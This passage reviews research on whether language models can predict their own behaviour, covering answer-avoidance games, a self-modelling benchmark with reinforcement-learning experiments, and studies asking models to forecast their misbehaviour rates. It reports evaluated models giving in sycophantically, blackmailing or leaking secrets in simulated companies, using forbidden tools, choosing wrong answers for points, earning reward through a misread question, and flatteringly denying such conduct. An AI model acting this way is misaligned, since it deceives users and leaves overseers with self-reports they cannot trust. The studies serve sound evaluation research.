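Models also change their answers when nothing in the prompt calls for it, as they did nearly 30% of the time in another of Ackerman's games. He therefore ran a control with almost the same prompt, in which the message was "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." If a model deliberately avoids its earlier answer, rather than only reacting to the new wording, it should change its answer more often when told that the answer was wrong than when told that it was lost.

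His measure is the extra change as a share of the largest possible extra change. If g is the rate of change in the game and n the rate in the control, the normalised lift is

(g − n) / (1 − n)

Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game. The lift is 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.375. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1, and one that ignored the message would score 0.

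Many of the 17 models and settings showed a lift above 0, and newer and larger models tended to do better. Ackerman calls the effect "modest and graded". Even the best model changed its answers only about half as much as it should have. When he used a milder prompt, with less insistence on choosing differently, models changed their answers less often, but the pattern across models stayed much the same.

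### Ruling out guesswork

A model can have a positive lift without having worked out its earlier answer. On a four-option question, a model that picks at random gives a different answer 75% of the time. If it changed 20% of its answers in the control, its lift would be 0.69, higher than any model reached. Ackerman therefore tested three strategies that would make a model change its answers more often without self-knowledge. The tests need the probabilities of the options, so they cover only multiple-choice questions and the 12 models and settings for which those probabilities are available.

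- **Choosing at random.** A model doing this would be right only at chance level on the questions it had originally got wrong. Every model with a significant lift did better than that.
- **Choosing an implausible option.** A model doing this would rarely pick its original second favourite. Most models with a lift picked it more often than chance when they changed their answer. An earlier interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, gives the rates for GPT-4.1 as 57% on science questions and 71% on factual ones. Picking blindly among the three other options would give 33%.
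- **Adding noise.** A model doing this would spread its probabilities more evenly in the game than it did originally. Grok 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off all did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o became more certain in the game.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, all from OpenAI, passed every check on both sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without reasoning passed on science but showed no lift on facts. Ackerman suspects that something in OpenAI's training after the initial text-prediction stage is responsible. The rise in noise in the other models may come from confusion over a prompt with a missing answer rather than a lack of self-knowledge. But most of them showed no such rise in the control, which differs by only a few words.

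Grok 3 could apparently state its answer and still fail to avoid it. When Ackerman let models hand questions to a teammate, Grok 3 sometimes volunteered what it would have answered. On factual questions this often matched its earlier answer, particularly when it had been confident. But on the same short-answer questions, it changed its answers no more often in the Second Chance game than in the control.

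The game also has no second model trying to avoid the first model's answer. A model told "Your answer was incorrect" can infer that a tempting option is wrong. It could then avoid the option that most test-takers would find tempting and choose the next best, without working out what it had said. That strategy would pass all three of Ackerman's checks. Ackerman could have tested whether GPT-4.1 has any advantage in avoiding its own answers by telling GPT-4o that GPT-4.1's answer was wrong and counting how often GPT-4o avoided it, but did not.

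### Close calls

In the refusal study, a model's predictions get worse where its behaviour is mixed. Because the study has only one response per wording, it can't show whether the model misjudged itself or was about equally likely to refuse or comply. Ackerman has each model's probabilities for the original answer, so he can measure how undecided the model was.

He found that the more undecided a model had been, the more likely it was to change its answer in the game. If models knew their own choices, we would expect the opposite. A model that originally gave one option 95% probability should easily identify and avoid it. A model whose options were nearly equally likely might not know which one it had picked, and would sometimes repeat it by accident. It would still change its answer about 75% of the time, because three of the four options are different.

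The observed pattern is closer to what happens when a model simply answers again. Without any self-knowledge, a fresh draw differs from the model's top option 5% of the time if that option has a probability of 95%, and 60% of the time if it has a probability of 40%. The lost-answer control removes this background change from the average, but not from Ackerman's question-by-question analysis of how change relates to uncertainty, so it could account for some of the pattern.

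Firm answers may also persist because the model is confident in them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes experiments in which a model received another model's advice while its own first answer was hidden. When the advice contradicted that answer, the model changed its answer up to 85% of the time, but it tended to keep its original choice if its initial confidence was above a certain level. A model that repeats an answer in the Second Chance game may therefore have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it and still judged it correct.

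A refusal study could adapt the lost-answer control by sending each request again, unchanged, in a new conversation and counting how often the model switched between refusing and answering. If GPT-5.2 switched often on its 75 mixed requests, its score of about two in three would be close to the best achievable. If it always responded the same way to the same wording, nearly all of its errors would be failures of self-prediction.

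## Predicting whether a change to the prompt will change the answer

Gondil sent each prompt to a model only once, so his data can't separate bad forecasts from unlikely samples. Zeng and colleagues' August 2026 benchmark runs the same prompt several times in many of its tests. It also asks models to predict whether their answer will stay the same if someone adds a sentence to the prompt. Reliable predictions would help developers who rewrite prompts or want to find out what caused a bad output.

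The researchers count a model as successful whenever its report matches what it does, whatever the report is based on. They call this ability self-modelling and don't claim that it involves privileged access.

### Nine tasks

Zeng and colleagues take their prompts from four public collections: school arithmetic, Python functions, requests that may be harmful, and questions that test for social bias. Most tasks involve one of 17 short edits to the prompt. One edit adds a hint that the answer is 42, another adds an instruction to include a print statement in the code, and another adds a claim that a kidnapper has the user's family.

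| Task | Question to the model | What the researchers compare the reply with |
|---|---|---|
| Flip decision | Will this edit change your answer? | Whether the most common answer differs between the two prompts |
| Flip rate | How likely is this edit to change your answer? | Share of pairs of runs, one from each prompt, that disagree |
| Feature rate | How likely is your output to have this feature? | Share of runs with the feature |
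| Self-accuracy | How likely are you to answer correctly? | Share of runs with the correct answer |
| Confidence recall | How confident were you in your answer? | The confidence the model gave when it answered |
| Choice of edit | Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | The edit with the highest flip rate |
| Component attribution | Which of three parts of the prompt affects your answer most? | The part whose removal changes the answer most often |
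| Output prediction | What will your whole output be? | The text of the actual output |
| Edit proposal | Write a small edit that would change your answer | Whether the edit changes it |

The first three tasks depend most directly on sampling. In one flip decision, Claude Opus 4.7 had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change whether most of its solutions contained an explicit loop. The original prompt asked for a function that finds the largest element of a list. In five runs, Opus wrote a loop twice and used Python's built-in max() three times. The edited prompt also asked for three helper variables named for_, while_ and range_, and all five runs contained a loop. The correct reply was therefore "Yes", but Opus had said "No", reasoning that it would still use max() and add some dummy variables.

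A majority vote over five runs is unreliable when the model's answers vary between runs. If Opus writes a loop 40% of the time on the original prompt, the majority of five runs will contain one about 32% of the time. In those cases, the label would have been "No" and Opus's prediction would have been correct.

The flip rate for the same example is 60%, because 15 of the 25 possible pairs of an original run and an edited run disagree. This measure also counts ordinary variation as an effect of the edit. In the earlier animal example, two runs agree on the second letter 58% of the time, so an edit that does nothing would still have a flip rate of 42%. A model that correctly judged the edit irrelevant and replied "0" would lose points.

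### Two wrong forecasts

In one arithmetic problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. Zeng and colleagues added a note saying that Alex's recorded weight in this dataset is 497 pounds.

With the note, GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. In a separate conversation, both models predicted that the note would not change their answer, because they would rely on the stated relationship between the weights. Chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since a model that gave 622 only half the time would do so in nine or more of ten runs about 1% of the time. In the actual runs, both models noticed the contradiction and usually followed the note instead of the arithmetic. They seem to have predicted the answer they thought was correct and assumed they would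 give it.

Claude Opus 4.7 also said "No", and the researchers marked this as right because it gave 622 in only three of ten runs. But its forecast was as unqualified as the other two. With yes-or-no scoring, a model gets full credit for saying it won't change its answer even if it does so almost a third of the time.

The second example is the feature-rate forecast from the first section, in which Opus 4.7 put its chance of calling certain built-in functions at 0.92. Its code had to measure how deeply parentheses are nested. It predicted that it would use max(), the usual way to track the deepest level, but it wrote a manual comparison in four of five runs. Its reasoning had mentioned the manual comparison but treated it as rare. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide, even with only five runs. The forecast scored 0.48, while a noncommittal 0.5 would have scored 0.91.

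Opus made a similar mistake on a problem about two people completing a jigsaw puzzle. The prompt included an instruction to give a smaller number than it had calculated, and Opus said this instruction affected its answer more than any other part of the prompt. But it had ignored the instruction in all five runs. Removing the request to convert the result into hours changed its answer every time.

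The researchers chose these cases to illustrate errors, so we can't infer from them how common such errors are. One case also looks partly like noise. The researchers asked Opus which of three edits was most likely to make it refuse a question about substances that bodybuilders abuse. It chose an instruction to assume the worst and refuse. Opus refused in none of the five runs with that instruction and in one of the five with a formatting instruction, so the formatting instruction was counted as the right answer. If the true refusal rate with the formatting instruction is 20%, five runs will contain no refusal about a third of the time. All three edits would then have tied, and Opus would have been right because the researchers accept any tied option.

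### What the skill score can reach

Skill is a model's gain over the dummy predictor. The dummy predictor always gives the most common reply on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks, and the average on tasks that ask for a probability. On the two free-text tasks, output prediction and edit proposal, the researchers set the dummy predictor's score to zero.

Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a skill of 0.147. They describe the models as far from the ceiling of +1, but most of the tasks don't allow a skill that high. On a yes-or-no task the dummy is right at least half the time, which limits skill to 0.5. With three options the limit is about 0.67. On a probability task, always giving the average has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so even a perfect forecaster can't improve on it by more than that. Averaged over the nine tasks, the limit is about 0.54.

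The ranking doesn't follow general ability. Qwen3-8B scored 0.108, about the same as the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (0.107) and well above Llama 3.3 70B (0.056). On flip decisions, some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several of the strongest models.

One reason is that a strong model may ignore most misleading edits, which leaves it little room to improve on the dummy. This can't be the only reason, because overall skill was not significantly correlated with how often a model's answers flipped. Of the nine statistics checked, only average accuracy correlated significantly with skill.

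The free-text tasks also dominate the average. Qwen3-8B had a skill of 0.489 on output prediction and 0.572 on edit proposal, while its average on the other seven tasks was −0.013. Edit proposal hardly tests self-knowledge. In training, GPT-OSS-20B had to edit a question about an art society's first annual exhibition so that its own answer would change. It replaced "first" with "second", which would work on almost any model.

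The measurements behind the ranking are also noisier than the worked examples suggest. To save money, the researchers ran each prompt only once for the 18-model comparison, so they couldn't take a majority answer. They requested temperature 0, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's services force temperature 1 when a model reasons before answering, so a single random draw stands in for the model's usual answer. On the weight problem, Opus 4.7's correct "No" would be marked wrong about 30% of the time. The researchers varied the temperature and the number of runs for Llama-3.1-8B and found little effect on its overall skill, but that model's temperature isn't forced.

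### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on examples from roughly 100 public datasets, excluding the four test collections. For each problem, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote edits, and the model to be trained answered both the original and edited prompts. These answers determined the labels.

Claude was told to write edits with misleading appearances, such as one that looks harmless but changes the answer. To a group theory question whose answer is −1, it added a request to first check that the operation satisfies closure. The check is trivial, and Qwen3-8B gave the same answer as before. When an edit didn't have the intended effect, Claude was shown the result and revised the edit.

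The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which each model wrote 16 replies per question, a program scored them, and training made the better ones more likely. A reply earned 0.5 points for a readable format and up to 1 more for accuracy. The table compares each model's skill on the benchmark before and after training on all the tasks together. The last row averages the seven tasks other than the free-text ones.

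| Task | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after | GPT-OSS before | GPT-OSS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | −0.007 | +0.092 | +0.108 | +0.120 | +0.080 | +0.127 |
| Flip decision | −0.107 | −0.003 | −0.068 | −0.089 | +0.082 | −0.027 |
| Flip rate | −0.110 | −0.015 | −0.069 | −0.073 | −0.048 | −0.040 |
| Feature rate | −0.116 | −0.006 | +0.050 | +0.056 | −0.103 | −0.037 |
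| Seven without free text | −0.104 | 0.000 | −0.013 | −0.002 | −0.027 | −0.001 |

Overall skill rose for all three models, though Qwen's gain is within the margin of error. The last row shows that on the seven tasks where the dummy has a real score, all three models scored almost the same as it did. They beat it on some of these tasks, such as choosing among three edits, where Llama and Qwen both reached 0.11. But on flip decisions and flip rates, none of the trained models did better than a predictor that uses only how often their answers change.

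Some of the improvement came from models learning to give replies that a program can read. A model's raw score is the share of its replies that are readable, multiplied by the average score of those replies. Suppose training raises the readable share from 80% to 100% and the average score from 0.6 to 0.7. The raw score then rises from 0.48 to 0.70, and about 41% of that gain comes from better predictions. The researchers attribute 88% of the gain to better predictions for Qwen, 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS. Before training, GPT-OSS often reached its word limit while still reasoning and never answered.

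A model can also earn the reward without much self-knowledge. Late in its training on confidence recall, GPT-OSS misread the question as being about whether it could explain the requested format, reported 95% confidence, and received the maximum reward.

### Uneven transfer

The researchers also trained each model on one task at a time and tested it on all nine. Llama's skill at choosing among three edits rose from −0.058 to +0.148 after it was trained only to identify the most influential part of a prompt. Training it to choose among the edits raised that skill only to +0.068.

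Training sometimes lowered a model's skill. Training on flip decisions alone lowered Qwen's skill on that task from −0.068 to −0.087 and GPT-OSS's from +0.082 to +0.013, though it raised Llama's from −0.107 to −0.021. Qwen's skill on feature rates fell from +0.050 to −0.150 after it trained on recalling its own confidence.

The researchers tried a second source of training data, in which a model predicts how a judge would score its behaviour in a long conversation if an earlier turn were changed. This improved Llama's and GPT-OSS's overall skill on the benchmark but lowered Qwen's.

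Supervised fine-tuning, the method Binder and colleagues used, transferred worse than reinforcement learning. When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama on example replies to flip-rate questions, its overall skill fell from −0.007 to −0.069 because the model produced gibberish on other question formats. Reinforcement learning on flip rates raised overall skill to +0.070.

Training on all the tasks lowered Qwen's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 74.3% to 69.7% and GPT-OSS's from 73.6% to 68.5%, while Llama's rose slightly.

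### Whether another model predicts as well

The researchers fine-tuned models on the flip-rate task and had them predict one another's behaviour. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama did. Binder and colleagues found the opposite when GPT-4o, the more capable model, tried to predict an older Llama. But Llama began with much less skill than Qwen, so the result may mostly reflect Qwen's general competence, and any inside information Llama had was not enough to close the gap.

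Qwen and GPT-OSS did each predict their own behaviour better than the other model did. On Qwen's behaviour, Qwen had a skill of 0.129 and GPT-OSS 0.067. On GPT-OSS's behaviour, GPT-OSS had 0.125 and Qwen 0.085. Zeng and colleagues label these as flip-rate scores, but 0.129 and 0.125 are also exactly the two models' average skills over all nine tasks after flip-rate training. Their skills on the flip-rate task were only −0.025 and +0.006. The comparison therefore probably covers the whole benchmark, including output prediction, where a model can succeed by answering the prompt as it normally would.

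Li and colleagues found a clearer advantage on a narrower version of the task. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether the hint would change the answer, which it did in about half the cases. Other models explained Qwen3-8B's behaviour less well than Qwen3-8B did.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on a wider range of edits and measured the effects more carefully. They ran each prompt 30 times and counted an edit as effective if it shifted the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it shifted the rate by 15 points or less. They discarded everything in between. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in one of 30.

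The gap between the two categories is wide enough that sampling noise rarely changes a label. Trained models predicted the effects of new edits much better than untrained ones, and the improvement carried over to prompts from a different source. However, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B did as well after training on each other's data as after training on their own, so the gains aren't evidence of privileged access.

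An outsider may find it easier to predict the effect of an edit than the second letter of a model's next word. The same misleading parameter name causes errors in many models, and anyone who understands why can predict the result without knowing which model is answering.

### Whether the training labels went out of date

Zeng and colleagues computed most of their training labels once, from each model before training. Training changes a model's behaviour, as it did in Binder and colleagues' experiments. The benchmark scores a trained model against its new behaviour, so outdated labels could lower its score.

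To check, the researchers periodically had Llama answer some of the training prompts again and replaced the old labels. They used AUC to measure how well Llama distinguished edits that changed its answer from edits that didn't. With supervised fine-tuning, refreshing the labels made little consistent difference. With reinforcement learning, the AUC was 0.70 with the original labels and between 0.51 and 0.67 with refreshed ones. Refreshing 500 examples at a time lowered the AUC more than refreshing 100.

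The researchers conclude that refreshing the labels isn't worthwhile. The reinforcement learning result is odd, though, because if the original labels were still accurate, replacing them should have changed very little. Labels that keep changing during training may be harder to learn from, which would hide any benefit of keeping them current.

*Introspective Coupling* suggests why old labels might do little harm. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on fixed labels to predict whether removing a cue, such as a suggested answer, would change its reply, and penalised changes in its ordinary behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat. Where the new behaviour disagreed with the old labels, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted further and the predictions fitted the original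 model better than the current one. Zeng and colleagues used no such penalty, but they trained only a small set of added weights, which they expect to leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged.

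## Predicting how often a model will misbehave

Zeng and colleagues asked models about one prompt at a time, but a developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs a rate, such as how often it will drop a correct answer when a user objects. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict such rates and compared the predictions with what the models did.

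Their sycophancy test uses 20 questions from each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. After the model answers a question, the user insists that a different option is right, and the researchers record whether the model gives in. The rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. If a model gets 16 chemistry questions right and abandons 8 of those answers, its rate for chemistry is 50%.

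The researchers also ask the model to predict its rate for each subject. They score the predictions with the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if the predicted rates rise exactly in line with the measured ones and 0 if the two are unrelated. Correlation ignores the overall level, so a model whose predictions are 20 points too low in every subject can still score 1. The score measures whether a model can tell in which situations it misbehaves more. A model that gives the same number for every subject scores 0.

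The other eight evaluations range from exam accuracy to blackmail in a simulated company. The twelve models are six small and mid-sized ones plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each of these three counted twice, with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar tuned their fifteen prediction methods on one part of the data and scored them once on the rest. Before scoring, they wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, of which nine occurred, one partly occurred and three did not.

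### The noise ceiling for measured rates

If a model's true rate for a subject is 50%, the rate measured on 16 questions has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. Even perfect predictions of the true rates would therefore not correlate perfectly with the measured rates.

Suppose the true rates differ between subjects with a standard deviation of 20 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 12. Variances add, so the measured rates have a variance of 400 + 144 = 544. If the researchers measured all subjects twice, the two sets of rates would correlate at 400/544, or 0.74. This is the reliability, the share of the measured variance that comes from true differences between subjects. Noise in both measurements lowers that correlation. A perfect predictor has no noise, so its correlation with one measurement is lowered only by the noise in that measurement. It equals the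 square root of the reliability, here 0.86, and is called the noise ceiling, c.

The researchers don't know the true rates, so they simulate repeat measurements. For the chemistry subject above, a program simulates one by flipping a fair coin 16 times. The program simulates two measurements for each subject and correlates the two sets. The researchers repeat this 300 times, average the correlations, and take the square root of the average.

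The analysis excludes six of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the reliability was below 0.5. It excludes another nine because the model never misbehaved in any test situation, which leaves nothing to rank. In one of the tests, for example, GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool.

This procedure probably sets the ceiling slightly too high. The simulation starts from measured rates, which already contain noise, and then adds more. In the example, it would treat all 544 as real variance, giving a reliability of 544/688, or 0.79, and a ceiling of 0.89 instead of 0.86. Even if a model's true rates were the same in every subject, the two simulated sets would share the noise of the original measurement and correlate at about 0.5, so the cutoff could let some unpredictable cases through. The error makes every method look a little further from perfect, but it doesn't favour any method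 because the ceiling is the same for all of them.

### How much of the behaviour is specific to one model

Models tend to give in to users on the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the average measured behaviour of the other models as a predictor that never consults the model under test. If its correlation with the tested model's rates is r_pool, the share of the behaviour that is specific to that model is

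1 − (r_pool / c)²

Dividing r_pool by the ceiling corrects for noise, and squaring the result gives the share of variance that the other models explain. On sycophancy r_pool is 0.67. With the ceiling of 0.86 from the example, other models would account for (0.67/0.86)², or about 61%, of the real differences between subjects. Self-knowledge could help only with the remaining 39%, the model-specific share.

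The published shares are 0.76 for demographic bias, 0.69 for handing a customer over to a human and 0.62 for using forbidden tools. The two lowest shares are for evaluations built from exam questions. On most of the evaluations, a model could therefore know a good deal about itself that other models' behaviour doesn't reveal.

### From a description to the exact questions

The researchers gave the predictors increasing amounts of information. The table shows the average correlation with the tested model's measured rates.

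| What the prediction uses | Who predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| The model's own measured rates in other situations | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |
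| Other models' measured behaviour | No model | +0.53 |

In the first row, the model reads a short description of the sycophancy test with the subject filled in, and says in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. Its replies are almost unrelated to its behaviour, but they are consistent, correlating at 0.8 to 0.95 when the researchers repeated the questions.

In the second row, the model predicts its rates for some subjects from its measured rates for others. When Claude Sonnet 4 made predictions as an outsider using the same records, they reached +0.29.

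In the third row, the model sees each exam question together with the user's objection and estimates how likely it is to give in. The researchers average the estimates over 20 questions to get a prediction for the subject. The model could in principle run through the exchange silently, as Binder and colleagues' fine-tuned models may have done. It still reached a median of only 0.27 of the noise ceiling, against 0.69 for the other models' behaviour, so measurement noise can't explain the poor result.

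The results differ a good deal between evaluations.

| Behaviour | From a description | From the exact questions | From other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.83 |
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| Choosing an answer it thinks wrong because it earns more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.89 |
| Favouring some demographic groups in loan, job or parole decisions | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
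| Handing an airline customer over to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Asserting under pressure something it doesn't believe | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Changing an airline booking against company policy | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.46 |

Exam accuracy is a special case because predicting it requires a model to know the right answer as well as its own. In the tests where a model acts as an agent, it sees only the opening of a long interaction, so a low score may mean that the interaction is hard to predict. Four of the first five rows are fairer tests because they are single exchanges, where the model sees everything that matters. Even the best score among these four is about half the score from predicting from the other models' behaviour.

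The researchers also observed the model's behavior in simulated scenarios instead of asking it for a prediction. Another model wrote new scenarios from the description, the tested model responded to them, and a third model judged the result. This method's average score was only +0.14, but on the blackmail scenarios it scored +0.56 and beat every other method. When the scenario writer saw the exact test material, the blackmail score fell to +0.27. The writer copied the email inbox format, but its scenarios rarely put the tested model under the pressure that had led to misconduct.

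### Taking the model out of the question

In the generic-subject control (fourth row of the first table), the model sees the same questions but predicts what capable AI agents in general would do. If the model had useful knowledge of itself, this change should lower its accuracy, but accuracy rose by 0.03 (95% interval from −0.03 to +0.10).

One objection to this control is that "out of 100 agents" may prompt a graded estimate where "would you" prompts a yes or no, so the two questions differ in more than their subject. Another is that the description still addressed the model as "you", so the model could have simulated itself and reported the result as a fact about agents in general.

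Blandfort and Pawar asked the six smaller models for predictions about themselves and about a typical assistant. They rewrote the descriptions in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. With the exact questions, predictions about themselves scored +0.37 and predictions about a typical assistant scored +0.38. With only a description, they scored +0.07 and +0.06. With the original second-person description, predictions about a typical assistant scored higher, at +0.19 compared with +0.11.

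When asked about itself from the original description, a model replied exactly 0 in 72% of cases, compared with 49% when asked about agents in general. Models seem to treat "would you" as a question about their policy and answer "I would not", whereas they answer the generic question with an estimate of how often the behavior happens.

Another check compares each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. Predictions made from the exact questions correlated at +0.27 with the predictor's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, an advantage of 0.02 for self-prediction.

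The researchers also had six models predict one another by name. On exam accuracy, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.07 at predicting its own strengths and weaknesses, while the other five scored +0.29 to +0.50 at predicting Llama's. When the models also saw the exam questions, they seemed to have an advantage in predicting themselves (+0.41) over others (+0.21). But a model's predictions about others matched its own behaviour (+0.28) better than theirs. It had apparently worked through the question and reported its own likely result, whichever model it was asked about. Binder and colleagues' cross-trained models did the same.

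Blandfort and Pawar still found some correlation between a model's predictions and its behaviour after removing what the other models' average already explained. This partial correlation was +0.12 (interval from +0.05 to +0.20) and came mostly from sycophancy and demographic bias. It is an upper estimate of self-knowledge, because it also includes anything that a careful reader could infer from the questions but this group of models missed.

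### Flattering answers

Asking models about themselves did consistently make their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves, or 2 points higher when they saw the questions. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is descriptive.

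Asking about agents in general removes much of the bias, but the individual predictions are about as far off. Over all the evaluations, the average error of predictions from a description was 27 percentage points for questions about agents in general and 25 for questions about the model. In the evaluation of choosing wrong answers for points, asking about agents in general overestimated the rate by 31 percentage points on average, while the flattering answers about the model were only 2 percentage points too low.

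On the forbidden-tool test, every model predicted that it would never use the forbidden tool, whatever the situation. Explaining what was being measured often made models predict less misbehavior. When the researchers described the points test as picking the wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction of how often it would do so fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%.

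To get past the denials, the researchers borrowed the list experiment from survey research. The model reports only how many items on a list it would do, and the researchers compare this number with its count for the same list without the sensitive item. The method used about half of all their prediction calls and yielded a correlation of 0.00. They also tried asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time, which worked for Llama 4 Maverick on the forbidden-tool test (+0.47) but not for the others.

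### Whether stronger models know themselves better

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not clearly do better than the smaller models. On the four evaluations that allow the comparison, their predictions from a description scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Given the exact questions, they scored +0.36 and the smaller models scored +0.32, and their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

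Turning on reasoning raised the score from the exact questions by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and lowered it by 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 5. The score from the generic question rose more, by 0.26 for GPT-5.5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Reasoning evidently helped these two models work out what any assistant would do with a given question.

The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve models, predictions from a description tended to be better for models with higher exam scores (r = 0.48), but a trend at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in eight. A study with more models might show that the trend is real.

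### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar next tried to teach self-knowledge to four open-weight models. They needed a habit that differs between models, and chose the acquiescence gap, a measure of how much a model leans towards saying "yes". If a model affirms a behaviour in 70 of 100 questions where "yes" affirms it, but in only 55 of 100 where "no" does, its gap is 15 points. Each training example showed the model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 it would answer "yes". The correct reply was the model's own measured rate, such as 83.

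The training worked, but like Binder and colleagues' training, it also changed the behaviour, so the record of it was out of date. Measuring again and retraining the original model on the new record would change the behaviour again. The aim is a fixed point, a model whose behaviour after training still matches the record it trained on. The researchers ran one round and measured how close each model came on 40 categories of question held out of training.

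| Model | Correlation with own gap before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

If a model's behaviour changed only a little, it matters less whether researchers score its predictions against the old behaviour or the new. For Gemma and DeepSeek the two scores are almost equal, so one round nearly reached a fixed point.

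Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama still partly describes its behaviour before training, but their table gives it a higher score on its new behaviour. Two of the table's columns may be swapped. If the table is right, Llama's predictions changed along with its behaviour, as GPT-4o's did in Binder and colleagues' second round of fine-tuning.

Training can also raise a model's score by making its behavior more typical. After training, Gemma's predictions of its own demographic bias improved by 0.41, but the other models' average also predicted Gemma better, by 0.12. Blandfort and Pawar subtract this 0.12 and attribute the remaining 0.29 to self-knowledge. The same calculation gives smaller gains for the other three models. None of the four consistently improved at predicting its own sycophancy or its exam accuracy by subject.

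Training of the kind Binder and colleagues used, with about 30,000 examples, raised Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its answer to a single prompt from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But when Llama predicted its misbehaviour rates from a description, the correlation between predicted and actual rates barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis close to self-simulation. On this view, training on single prompts only has to teach a model to report an answer it is already computing. A rate across many situations depends on how the model would respond to each one, so it doesn't exist in any single computation. Training can at best store the rate as a memorised fact, which wouldn't transfer to other kinds of situation. One test would be to train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity and see whether it can recover the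 model's own rates.

### Where stated preferences do predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute got much stronger correlations by asking models about their preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they had five unnamed frontier models choose between pairs of entities that a person might donate to, and used the choices to rank all 72 entities. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to. The ranking based on this advice correlated with the first at 0.94 to 0.98. All five models were also more likely to refuse to give advice about the entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

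These tests differ from a forecast of misbehaviour in several ways. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, so a model can answer both consistently without predicting anything about itself. To reduce refusals, the researchers also told the models that the choice was subjective, and they note that this may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. They don't report whether one model's preferences would have predicted another's advice equally well. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, most of the apparent self-knowledge disappeared under that comparison.

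The link between preferences and behaviour weakened as the task became less like the original question. Slama and colleagues told the models that a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the reverse, and two showed no clear effect. The differences were under 1 percentage point. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports highly consistent choices. A ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the rest, but the paper finds a gap between these preferences and behaviour.

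How closely a model's stated values match its choices also depends on which answers it may give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to rank sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared each ranking with the values the model favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. When they forced Llama 3.1 405B to choose in both, the correlation was about 0.2. When they let it answer "depends" or "equal" while ranking the values and ignored those replies, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Allowing those replies in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to around zero for many models, because they seldom chose a side. A model's stated values may therefore describe its choices fairly well when it has a firm preference and has to choose.

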